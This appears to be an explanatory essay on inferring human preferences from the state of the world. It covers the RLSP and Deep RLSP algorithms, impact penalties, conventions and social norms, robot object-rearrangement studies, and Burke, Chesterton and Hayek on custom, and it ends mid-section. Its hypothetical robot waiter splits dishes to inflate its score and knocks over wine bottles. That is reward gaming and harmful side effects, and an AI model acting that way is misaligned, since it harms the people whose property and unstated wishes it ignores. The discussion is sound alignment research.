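# Can an AI read human values off the existing state of the world?

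## What it means to read values from the state of the world

Status-quo inference means drawing conclusions about what people want from the current state of the world. The state of the world is how things are arranged at a given moment, including both the objects in a room and the institutions of a society. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers became interested in this kind of inference because people who give a machine a task rarely list everything it should leave alone. People have shaped the state of the world to suit what they care about, so an AI system might learn some of these unstated wishes from it.

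Suppose someone tells a house robot to fetch a book from the far side of a living room. An elaborate house of cards stands on a low table in its path. Nobody has mentioned the cards, but the robot concludes that it should not knock them down and goes the long way round.

That conclusion looks sound. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) tells the story with a human visitor instead of a robot, and argues that the visitor knows to be careful by reasoning about the past. Cards do not stack themselves, so somebody must have put a good deal of effort into these, and a person who did not care about the result would not have bothered. The paper rejects experience as an explanation because most people have never walked in on a giant house of cards, and instinct because our hunter-gatherer ancestors did not come across such things.

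The reasoning that worked for the cards fails in an office where every employee puts money into an envelope for each colleague's birthday, though nobody likes the custom. The presents are dull and the sums add up, and all the employees would be glad to see the custom end, but each believes that the others care about it and would think badly of anyone who gave nothing. An AI system that keeps the office accounts would find a full envelope every few weeks and wrongly infer that the employees want the custom to go on, because they keep giving up money for it.

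### Two steps

The robot's detour rests on two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is from the state of the world to what people want: the cards are standing, so somebody wants them to stand. The second is from what people want to what an AI should do: somebody wants the cards to stand, so the robot should go around them. A footnote by Lindner and Shah describes someone who could make the first inference without the second. A visitor who likes to see things fall might want to flatten the card house on sight, but would still know that this counted as destruction.

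Inferring what people want from the state of the world goes wrong when something other than their wants produced that state. It may be the result of an accident, a previous tenant's work, or a plan that everyone has since dropped. In the office, the cause is fear of disapproval. The employees want to stay on good terms with one another, so an observer who reads the envelope as a sign of enthusiasm has inferred the wrong want.

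A robot that reads people's wants perfectly can still act wrongly on them. The person who built the card house may ask the robot to clear the table for dinner. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe a messy room that contains no sign that its owner wants it tidy, though the owner may have just told the robot to clean. They think the robot should ideally ask, but leave open how it should generally weigh instructions against the state of the world. Other people's claims matter as well. A padlock on the fridge in a shared flat is excellent evidence that one flatmate wants to keep another out, but that doesn't mean a robot should help. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) sees no clear reason why the preferences people show in their behaviour should have authority over an AI. People want things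 that harm them, they want to run other people's private lives, and those who have had little often learn to want little. This objection draws on the old distinction between facts and values, on which no description of what people do or believe settles what anyone ought to do.

Discovering what people want and deciding whether an AI should follow those wants are separate steps, and an argument about one doesn't settle the other. Proving that a whole town loves its Sunday closing doesn't show that an AI should refuse to book a plumber on a Sunday. Similarly, an argument that popular wants do not bind an AI gives no reason to think those wants are hard to discover.

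### How a state can be evidence

Inferring a person's goal from their actions is an inverse problem, the reverse of predicting their actions from a known goal, and inverse problems usually have more than one answer. *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape*, a 2026 paper on social inference, gives the example of an adult walking behind a child. The adult may be a parent ready to catch the child or a stranger about to overtake, and an onlooker has to watch for a while to tell which. An observer who has only the resulting state is worse off, because the actions are over and can no longer be watched. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, propose that people handle this by mentally reconstructing the events that left the traces. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of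 Our Past*, argue that physical and social reasoning are intertwined in this way from early in life.

One rule governs all such inferences. A state is evidence for a preference only if that preference makes the state more likely than its rivals do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, puts this exactly. For two rival hypotheses A and B about what people want, and an observed state s:

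odds of A over B after seeing s = odds before seeing s × [ P(s given A) ÷ P(s given B) ]

The fraction in brackets determines how far the observed state shifts the robot's odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before it looks, the robot puts the chance that anyone in the household wants a card house on that table at 1 in 100, and the chance that nobody cares at 99 in 100. If someone does want one, the chance of finding it standing at a given moment might be 1 in 5. If nobody cares, the cards must have got into that shape without anyone trying, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100,000. The state is then at least 20,000 times more likely if someone wants the card house than if nobody cares, so odds of 99 to 1 against become at least 200 to 1 in favour.

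The robot learns almost nothing from dust on the same table. Dust settles whether people like it, dislike it mildly or never think about it, so the fraction stays near 1. Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude more generally that the informative features of the world are those that take effort to create or maintain, rather than those that arise by themselves.

The office example shows the limit of that lesson. Effort rules out the possibility that the employees are indifferent and under no pressure. But it doesn't show whether they enjoy the custom or dread being the one who gave nothing, because the envelope is about equally likely to be full in both cases. The fraction is about 1, so seeing the envelope should barely change how likely the AI thinks one explanation is relative to the other. The AI's mistake was to compare liking only with indifference. Considering too few alternatives does little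 harm with cards on a table, but with customs and institutions the explanation left out may well be the true one.

### Preferences, values and rewards

"What people want" can mean several things. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as evaluations that are subjective, meaning they belong to someone, and comparative, unlike a judgment that something is good. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they ever pick X when Y is also available.

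The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample to this rule. Erna, a dinner guest, takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one last apple, but takes the apple when the basket holds an apple and an orange. By the rule, she ranks taking nothing at least as high as taking the apple, and taking the apple at least as high as taking nothing, so she must be indifferent between them. In fact she wants the apple, and left it the first time out of politeness. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether a preference is a state of mind that lies behind choices or only a pattern in the choices themselves.

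A value is what a person would stand by on reflection, which may differ from the preference their behaviour shows. A smoker who lights up reveals a preference for the cigarette, but may on reflection stand by the wish to quit. Gabriel also uses "value" for facts about what is good or bad, regardless of what anyone believes. Much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, treats preferences as a good enough stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against this because a preference ranking loses most of the meaning that values have for the people who hold them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that a ranking carries no information about justification or social meaning. For example, a robot may know that a resident prefers standing cards to fallen ones without knowing whether the cards are part of a bet or a memorial.

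A reward function is a formula that scores states, and engineers use it to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use a common form:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each f measures a feature of the state s, and each θ is the weight on that feature. For the living room, f₁ might be 1 when the robot has the book and f₂ might be 1 when the cards are standing. An engineer who thought only about the book would set θ₁ to 10 and leave θ₂ at 0. A robot that maximises this score loses no points by going straight through the cards, even though it can predict that they will fall.

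Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the weights in its reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, describes the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method needs some assumption, such as optimality, about how well the agent pursues its goals in order to infer those goals from its behaviour. Ordinary IRL uses observations of someone acting, whereas Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, starts from a single state and considers the histories that could have led to it.

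### Coordination, conventions and norms

Everything so far applies to a person living alone, but many people produce most of the world together, each responding to the others. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and it has names for the possible outcomes.

People face a coordination problem when they would all benefit from matching their actions and there is more than one way to match them. Suppose two friends have agreed to have dinner but forgot to say where, and they cannot reach each other. Either of two restaurants would do, as long as both friends choose the same one.

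An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing only their own behaviour. When a phone call drops, it is an equilibrium for one person to ring back and the other to wait, because if both ring they get a busy signal, and if both wait neither gets a call. Each might prefer to wait, so as not to pay for the call. So an equilibrium need not be everyone's first choice, and it can be no one's.

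In an inefficient equilibrium, everyone does worse than under another pattern they could all have followed. For example, a family stays on a messaging app they all find worse than its competitor, because anyone who switched alone would have nobody to message. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the textbook case, Rousseau's stag hunt. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare, but one who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0. Once both are hunting hare, neither gains by switching alone. An observer who saw them catching only hares could easily make the mistake of thinking they prefer hare to stag.

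A convention is a solution to a coordination problem that people follow because others do, even though another would have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. In the standard analysis, which the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969, everyone follows the regularity, expects the others to follow it, and has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers general conformity, so long as nearly all conform, and would have preferred general conformity to some rival regularity had nearly all followed that one. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The condition about a rival regularity makes it harder to infer values from the status quo, because people may follow a convention without preferring it to the alternative. For example, American traffic is good evidence that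 drivers want to avoid collisions but very poor evidence that they prefer the right-hand side.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that individuals, and not only groups, develop conventions, as arbitrary patterns that coordinate their past and future selves. If that is right, a robot that finds the spoons in the left-hand drawer has learnt that their owner wants to be able to find them, but perhaps nothing about whether the owner prefers the left-hand drawer to the right.

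A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri places social norms in situations where interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. For example, someone cutting a cake is tempted to take the biggest slice but follows the norm of cutting equal ones. On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe enough others follow it and enough others expect them to do so, perhaps with the threat of a penalty. Brushing one's teeth is a habit rather than a social norm, since people do it whatever they expect of their neighbours.

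A rule can meet the definition even if nobody likes it, and Bicchieri says explicitly that everyone may follow a norm that most people dislike. The birthday envelope is an example.

### Four views and what divides them

There are four broad, competing views on how far an AI should trust what it infers about human values from the state of the world. The most hopeful view is that people have been acting on their surroundings for so long that the world is already largely to their liking, so an AI does well to preserve whatever took effort to make. A more conservative view is that customs that have lasted for generations may contain practical knowledge that nobody alive can put into words, so an AI should be slow to override them even where it can find no reason for them. Sceptics about observation reply that the same behaviour fits many different combinations of wants and errors, and that no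 amount of data is enough to tell which combination is right without assumptions from elsewhere. Critics of the status quo add that existing arrangements reflect who had the power to impose them and what everyone else learned to put up with.

This disagreement is partly philosophical, but much of it depends on four factual questions. One is how long arrangements outlast the reasons for them. If they fade soon after people stop wanting them, the present state of the world reflects fairly recent wants, but if they persist for centuries, it may reflect what people now dead wanted. Another question is whether people who follow a norm endorse it, or whether pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it, is common enough to make norms unreliable evidence of what people value.

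It also matters whether an AI can tell an enforced norm from a habit. An AI that could would have another hypothesis to test against the full envelope, which would partly answer the sceptics' objection. Another question is whether acting on the inference makes the existing state harder to change. If a robot walks round a house of cards, the owner can still clear the cards away tomorrow. But if the office system starts deducting birthday money from salaries because the envelope was always full, the envelope will be full next month whatever anyone wants, and the system will treat that as new evidence that the custom is popular.

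## The case that people have already arranged the world to suit them

People who give instructions mostly ask for changes. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as requests to change the state of a house, and point out that most possible changes would be unwelcome. They imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for every dish it serves, with earlier dishes counting for more. That robot has a reason to track oil across clean furniture, because cleaning itself takes time and earns nothing, and to knock over a cabinet of wine bottles if that lets it serve faster. It could also raise its score by splitting one dish into several small ones. People seldom think to mention preferences that are already met. Whoever wrote the reward wanted none of this behavior, but the furniture was clean and the bottles were upright when they wrote it.

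Shah and colleagues use this explanation of forgetfulness to argue that the state of the world is evidence of what people want. People leave such wishes out of their instructions because their surroundings already satisfy them, and the surroundings do so because people have been acting there. If that is right, the surroundings should be most informative about the wishes that instructions are most likely to omit. Shah reaches that conclusion through a theoretical analysis in the 2020 dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, which finds that a single observed state is particularly well suited to showing which parts of it should not change.

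### Penalties for changing things

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came close to this idea three years before the RLSP paper. It describes a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. The robot's designer could subtract points for the vase, but not for everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be harmful on average because they disturb a status quo that "may reflect human preferences". A few pages later they make the stronger claim that the environment is "already pretty good according to our preferences", so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

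"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats the environment's already being pretty good as a reason to make robots reluctant to change it, not as a way to learn what people want. One way to do this is to penalize a robot for its impact. Any such penalty needs a baseline, a state to compare the result with. If the baseline is the state in which the robot started, the robot will resist changes that anyone else makes, and might return a chair to its old place each time somebody moves it. A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had stood still. The robot is then not penalized for other people's changes, though standing still is not always harmless, as when the robot is holding a heavy box. The designer must also choose how to measure change, since a spinning fan can count as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing.

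Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot's power to affect things, using a quantity called empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent's actions control its future. But this penalty can overlook large effects and even encourage damage. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds very little to the robot's empowerment, because the robot has only two options, to press it or not. And a robot could lower its empowerment by smashing the vase now, which removes the option of smashing it later.

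Even a well-designed penalty applies to welcome effects as well as harmful ones. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that buys a coffee instead of making one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine. A robot that knew which changes people minded would not need to avoid every change.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the two advisers on Shah's dissertation, makes a related argument in his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019). He asks how a robot that is very unsure what people want can do anything useful when someone sends it for coffee. The robot learns from the request that coffee is worth more than it had assumed, and its ignorance about everything else does no harm so long as it leaves everything else unchanged. Russell argues that leaving things unchanged is usually good because the world is roughly in the "stationary distribution"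 of agents acting on their preferences. A stationary distribution gives the share of time that a system spends in each of its states once it has settled. In a kitchen where somebody washes up every evening, the plates are dirty for a few hours a day and clean for the rest, so a robot that arrives at a random moment will probably find them clean.

Russell's version has the advantage of applying even when people haven't finished arranging the world. But they must have acted on much the same preferences for long enough for things to settle. That condition is easier to meet in a kitchen than in a country that changed its constitution last year.

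Both arguments support caution about whatever a request leaves out, but not about the request itself. Shuffling a room's contents at random will almost certainly make the room worse, but painting the walls green because the owner asked is not a random change.

### A vase and five trips

How much an intact vase tells a robot depends on how many chances people have had to break it. Suppose Alice regularly crosses a room by one of three equally short routes, and one of them runs straight over a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a route at random and spares it on two thirds of her trips. If she is careful, she spares it on 99% of them. The numbers are invented, and the robot starts from even odds between the two. After five trips the vase is still whole:

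P(intact, if careful) = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

P(intact, if indifferent) = (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.132

P(careful, given intact) = 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 0.132) ≈ 0.88

The robot should now be about 88% confident that Alice is careful. After one trip it should be about 60% confident, and after twenty, more than 99.9%. But if the vase stands in a corner that none of the routes touches, Alice will leave it intact whether she is careful or indifferent, and the robot should stay at 50% however many trips she makes. So a vase that has survived a week in a busy hallway is better evidence of care than one that has stood for ten years in an attic nobody visits.

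### How RLSP works

RLSP extends this calculation to many features and many possible pasts. Shah and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot has an accurate model of what every action does in the room and a list of the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases.

The algorithm starts from a model of how Alice behaves. It treats her as noisily rational: she usually takes the better action, and does so more reliably the more she stands to lose. For an action a in state s, given reward weights θ,

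π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′; θ))

where the sum covers every action a′ open to her. Q is roughly the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and then carries on in the same noisy way. When two actions tie, she takes each half the time. A lead of 1 point raises the better one to 73%, and a lead of 5 points to more than 99%. The careful Alice of the last example fits this model if a broken vase costs her about 3.9 points, since she then takes the route over the vase about once in a hundred trips.

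The designers tell the robot how noisy Alice's choices are; it does not learn this from the room. They have to make some assumption of this kind because, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved, it is impossible to separate a person's wants from their mistakes using behaviour alone.

The next step deals with the missing history. The robot sees only the present state, s₀, and assumes that Alice has been acting for some number of time steps, T. A history τ is one complete sequence of states and actions that she might have gone through. Its probability is the product of the probability of its starting point, the probability of each action she took, and the probability that the world responded as it did. The algorithm adds up the histories that end in the observed state:

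p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all τ that end in s₀

Five trips with three routes each make 3⁵ = 243 possible histories, of which 32 leave the vase whole. An indifferent Alice is equally likely to produce any of the 243, so the probability that the vase survives is 32/243, the 0.132 found above. A careful Alice produces one of those 32 about 95% of the time.

RLSP then searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It starts from a guess and repeatedly nudges it in the direction given by the gradient:

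∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

The last term is the correction that ordinary IRL would make if the robot had watched history τ happen. It raises the weight of features that appeared more often in that history than expected under the current guess, and lowers the weight of those that appeared less often. Since the robot didn't watch, it averages the corrections over all the histories, counting each in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current guess. Suppose the guess is that Alice doesn't mind broken vases. If that were true, she would probably have broken the vase by now, but it is unbroken in every history that fits the evidence, so the correction lowers the weight on broken vases. Dynamic programming builds up the sum one time step at a time, so the computer doesn't have to list every history, but it still has to list every state.

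A robot that followed only the inferred reward would mostly stand still, because the method assumes that Alice ended up in s₀ by pursuing what she wanted. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward that she specified:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

The number λ sets how much weight her instruction gets relative to what the robot has inferred. It was tuned by hand, both for this method and for the rival methods.

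### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a robot that simply followed the specified reward and with two robots that also paid a penalty for change. The deviation penalty charges for any difference between the room's features now and at the start. The reachability penalty, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues devised in 2018, charges the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been had it done nothing. When the robot knew where Alice had started, the results were:

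| Test | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
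| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase test, Alice sends the robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Either penalty is enough to keep the robot from breaking the vase. The next test adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot breaks the train immediately, because a working train keeps changing the room and a broken one stays still. RLSP gives broken trains a negative weight and the train's position no weight, since the position doesn't help explain the state of the room.

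The apple test gives the robot no instructions. It finds three apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, infers that somebody picked them, and starts picking more. Neither penalty can produce this behaviour, because a penalty only gives the robot a reason to hold back. In the battery test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One of the two original batteries is gone and the train is running, so RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivers the second battery even when she has asked it only to go to the door. RLSP also infers that she dislikes batteries. She would have done nearly the same thing whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or keep the train running, and the robot can't tell which from a single state. The mistake is harmless here, but it would do damage if Alice were saving the last battery for a smoke alarm.

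RLSP fails when the vase is far from any sensible route Alice could have taken to her goal. It gives broken vases a weight close to zero, so the robot breaks the vase on the way to its own destination. That weight is correct given the evidence, for the reason explained in the five-trips example: Alice never had an occasion to spare the vase. The robot spares the vase under both penalties because neither penalty depends on what Alice wanted.

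The failure disappears when the robot does not know where Alice started and treats every starting point as equally likely. She might then have started at the purple door, from which the shortest way to her goal runs over the vase, so the intact vase suggests that she avoided it on purpose. Shah and colleagues note that it is strange for the robot to do better when it knows less, and explain that considering more possible pasts keeps the algorithm from overfitting to a few. But the robot reached the right answer by relying on trips that Alice never made, and it would have reached the same answer if she didn't care about the vase.

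The effect of misestimating T, the length of the past, depends on the direction of the error and on what the robot is trying to learn. If the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little, because those actions could have served almost any goal. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns well what not to do, because a vase that is intact after a hundred steps is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it than one that is intact after ten. It does worse at learning tasks, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice doesn't much want them. At worst, performance fell to roughly what the specified reward achieved alone. But Alice wants the vase intact in every test that contains one, so exaggerating the evidence for that could only help. A harder test would have included an Alice who didn't care about the vase and had avoided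 breaking it by luck.

### What the method takes for granted

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic and present the gridworlds as a proof of concept. The robot has to know how the world works, because otherwise it cannot distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that didn't know that dust settles by itself could conclude that Alice made her vases dusty on purpose. The robot depends just as much on the list of features, which the researchers wrote by hand, because no weight on any feature can protect something missing from the list.

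The method also assumes that Alice had finished what she was doing when the robot observed the state. But people make long plans, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might infer bad rewards if it sees only part of a plan. For example, a robot that arrives halfway through a redecoration could infer that its owner wants the furniture kept under dust sheets.

The inferred reward also favours leaving things as they are, which Shah calls a "status quo bias". This bias follows from the assumption that the present state is already what people were aiming for, so more data of the same kind won't remove it. Adding the specified reward to the inferred one is a crude remedy, since the two will often conflict and λ only determines which one prevails. Shah and colleagues suggest having the robot ask Alice, and also separating the things she wants kept from the task she was doing. The dissertation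 treats the inferred reward as a starting belief that the robot revises as it interacts with her.

Shah and colleagues' most interesting counterexample is oxygen. People very much want the atmosphere to contain it, but they didn't put it there, and it is there in spite of what they do. Because RLSP infers preferences from the effort people have made, it infers no preference for breathable air. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. The deviation penalty, which looked clumsy in the toy train example, would do better here, because a robot penalized for every change has a reason to leave the air alone, whatever produced it. RLSP can learn only from what people have done to make the world suit them, which leaves out conditions that suit them but that they didn't create.

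### From grids to simulated bodies

Listing every state is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld. Lindner and Shah avoided this with Deep RLSP, which samples possible pasts instead of adding them all up. They trained one neural network to predict which action probably came just before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. The program starts from the observed state and applies the two networks in turn to simulate a plausible past, step by step backwards. It then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, choosing the actions that Alice would take under the current guess about her reward. It uses the difference between the two runs to correct the guess. If the backward run contains a whole vase and the forward run a broken one, the program lowers the weight on broken vases.

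Another network learns the features from recorded experience, so nobody has to list them. The reward is still a weighted sum of those features. Lindner and Shah did not let a network learn the reward without this restriction, because a single state holds so little information that the network would probably learn to reward only that exact state.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An ordinary learning program trained on the true reward stood in for Alice, so no human took part, and Deep RLSP received 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of the program's behaviour. With the cheetah, a two-legged runner, the program scored 13,236 at running forwards, while Deep RLSP scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten. On balancing a pole, Deep RLSP scored about 300 out of 1,000, while a standard imitation method that was also given the program's actions scored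 the full 1,000.

A much simpler method often did as well or better. It ignored the past and rewarded the robot for keeping its features close to the average of the snapshots. It scored 12,829 at running backwards from ten snapshots, about 96% of the expert's score, while Deep RLSP scored 7,917. Lindner and Shah were surprised, and suggest that a single state specifies running very well. Each snapshot records the speed of the joints as well as their position, so it shows which way the cheetah is running, whereas a photograph of a living room contains no comparable information.

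Simulating the past did help with less obvious behaviour. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing similar. Learning to jump took 50 snapshots, perhaps because a single frame of a body in mid-air could come from many jumps. In the original gridworlds, using the hand-written features, Deep RLSP succeeded wherever RLSP had, while averaging failed in several.

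The experiments show that a state can reveal a skill when one competent agent produced it on purpose. Lindner and Shah make clear that a home is very different, since a room may be messy only because its owner is busy. In any realistic setting, many people also shape the state at once, each constrained by the others. Lindner and Shah expect this to require new algorithms.

### What robots infer from where people keep things

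Research on household robots has since taken up a narrower version of the problem, using where people have put some things to predict where they would want the rest. These systems look for patterns in how a person has arranged objects before and in what is already on the shelves, rather than reconstructing the past as RLSP does.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, built a test called PARSEC by paying 72 online workers to arrange household objects in settings such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one setting, which gave 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. In the test, a robot saw five of a worker's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the missing objects.

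Their system, which uses GPT-4 to summarise a person's habits, put 59% of objects on the surface that the person had chosen. A system given only the current, half-filled shelves got 37% right in familiar settings and 31% in new kinds of setting. Knowledge of the past may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker system did not use a large language model and so lacked GPT-4's general knowledge of kitchens. A GPT-4 system that used one randomly chosen past arrangement, and not the current shelves, reached 44%. Both GPT-4 systems used a 2023 version of the model, and current versions might do considerably better.

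Several arrangements by one person can show how flexible their preferences are, which a single arrangement cannot. One worker put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times. A robot that saw only one of these arrangements might conclude that the jar belonged on that shelf, but if it saw them all, it could tell that the worker didn't much mind which shelf the jar was on. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people varied more in this way than the rule-following characters in earlier datasets, so they designed their system to record several acceptable places for the same object.

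Placement accuracy measures how well a robot predicts where someone put an object, which may not be where they wanted it. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore asked 108 other people to judge how well the robots' arrangements matched each user's apparent preferences. Depending on the type of furniture, the raters judged their system a perfect match in 38% to 61% of cases. They accepted many placements that the accuracy score counts as errors, but like the robots, they had to guess the user's preferences from how that user had arranged things.

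These systems are generally built on the assumption that whatever is already on the shelf belongs there. Ramachandruni and Chernova admit that a coffee mug left in the fridge by chance in a past arrangement can mislead their system. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, dropped the assumption for the current scene. In their system, a small model trained on one person's past arrangements proposes a place for each object, and a language model decides only when the small model's uncertainty is high. The system scored 61% on PARSEC. They then built a second test with deliberate mistakes. With two of ten visible objects in the wrong place, their system's accuracy fell only from 35.9% to 35.4%, and Ramachandruni and Chernova's fell from 24.3% to 22.9%.

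That robustness is less impressive than it looks, because errors were added only to the current scene and the robot still had five past arrangements without them. The test did not cover a household that has kept something in the wrong place for years. It did include objects that the user would prefer the robot to leave alone. Collin and Ayub's system recognised 47% of these, and the older one 22%. None of these figures come from real homes. A language model invented the users and their arrangements, and Collin and Ayub warn against treating the data as validated human preferences.

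The arrangement of objects also leaves out much of what a robot would need to know about them. A chipped mug at the back of a cupboard may be rubbish or an heirloom, and its position doesn't show which. *EgoAsk* (2026), on teaching household robots about people's belongings, includes ownership, emotional value and the norms for handling other people's things in what a robot needs to know, along with where things go.

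In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, twice in each, and rate how satisfied they were. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about four possible motives for their arrangements: fitting things into the space, keeping often-used things within reach, grouping things that go together, and putting things where most people would expect to find them.

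People agreed little about where things should go. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two layouts by dividing the number of placements they shared by the total number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27. Two people who each place ten objects and agree on four would score 0.25. Overlap was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), probably because stoves, sinks and fridges determine where more things go. How one household arranges its cupboards is therefore weak evidence of what its neighbours want, even where it is good evidence of what that household wants.

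Fashae and colleagues also had a planning program arrange the objects, using the weight each person gave to the four motives. For the four participants they chose as examples, the program matched 40% to 90% of the person's own placements, and it did worst for someone who rated all four motives about equally.

Three of the motives were associated with greater satisfaction. Each step up in how much people had fitted things to the space, or grouped them by use, roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, and each step up in keeping things within reach nearly doubled them. The link with the remaining motive, putting things where other people would expect to find them, was too weak to distinguish from chance. That motive overlaps with the others, so it may matter more than the result suggests. But it also has the least to do with the person's own taste, and a robot looking at the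 finished shelf cannot tell which objects were placed for that reason.

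## The case that long-lived customs carry knowledge

A robot can ask the person who arranged a shelf why it is arranged that way, but people who follow an old custom often can't explain it, because they learned it from their parents, who may not have known the reason either. Conservative writers have long argued that such customs deserve respect anyway. In their view, a custom that has lasted for generations has come through more trials than anyone alive could run, so its survival is evidence that it does some good, even if nobody can say what.

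On this argument, an old custom suggests that following it helps people get something else they want, such as enough food or healthy children. They may find the custom itself a nuisance. In this it differs from an unbroken vase in a busy hallway, which suggests that somebody wants the vase itself whole.

### Burke, Chesterton and Hayek

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) is the classic statement of the case. Burke, a British politician, was attacking revolutionaries who wanted to rebuild France's government from first principles. He regarded government as an experimental science that requires more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. A measure that does harm at first may eventually turn out well, a promising scheme may end badly, and a country's prosperity may depend on something that looks trivial. Burke wanted people to draw on the "general bank and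 capital of nations, and of ages" instead of each relying on a small private stock of reason.

Burke asks for "infinite caution" before anyone pulls down an institution that has served society's common purposes tolerably well for ages, so his conclusion covers only institutions that have worked as well as lasted. He is less careful when he defends prejudice, by which he means inherited opinion, partly on the grounds that a person can act on it at once in an emergency, while someone who has to reason will hesitate. That is a good argument for having settled habits, but it supports bad habits as much as good ones. Burke also complains that people consider things in the state in which they find them, without enough attention to the causes that produced them. An AI that looked only at the present state of the world would make the same mistake.

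The English writer G. K. Chesterton, in *The Thing* (1929), turned the argument into a rule about a fence across a road. If a reformer wants to clear the fence away because they see no use for it, Chesterton would refuse permission until they can explain what it is for. Someone built the fence deliberately, so they must have had a reason. The robot reasoned about the house of cards in the same way. The rule stops protecting the fence if the reformer learns its purpose and finds that the purpose was bad or that the fence no longer serves it. Zarncke and Bloom's *Chesterton's fence*, an entry on a website for AI alignment research, connects the rule with modesty about one's own judgement. Chesterton infers only that someone once thought the fence would be good "for somebody", who may have been the landowner rather than the people who use the road.

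The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a rule could be useful even if nobody had designed it for a purpose. In *Freedom Reason and Tradition*, which the Center for Economic Liberty reposted in 2014, he praises a tradition of thought about liberty that began in England and tried to interpret institutions that had grown up spontaneously and that people only partly understood. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) argues that moral rules spread because the groups that happened to follow them grew in numbers and wealth, though many members disliked the rules and could not justify them. If Hayek is right, Chesterton's reformer may look for the fence's original purpose and find that there never was one, even though the fence is useful. A rule's survival would also be very poor evidence that people like it.

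### Why nobody skips the last steps

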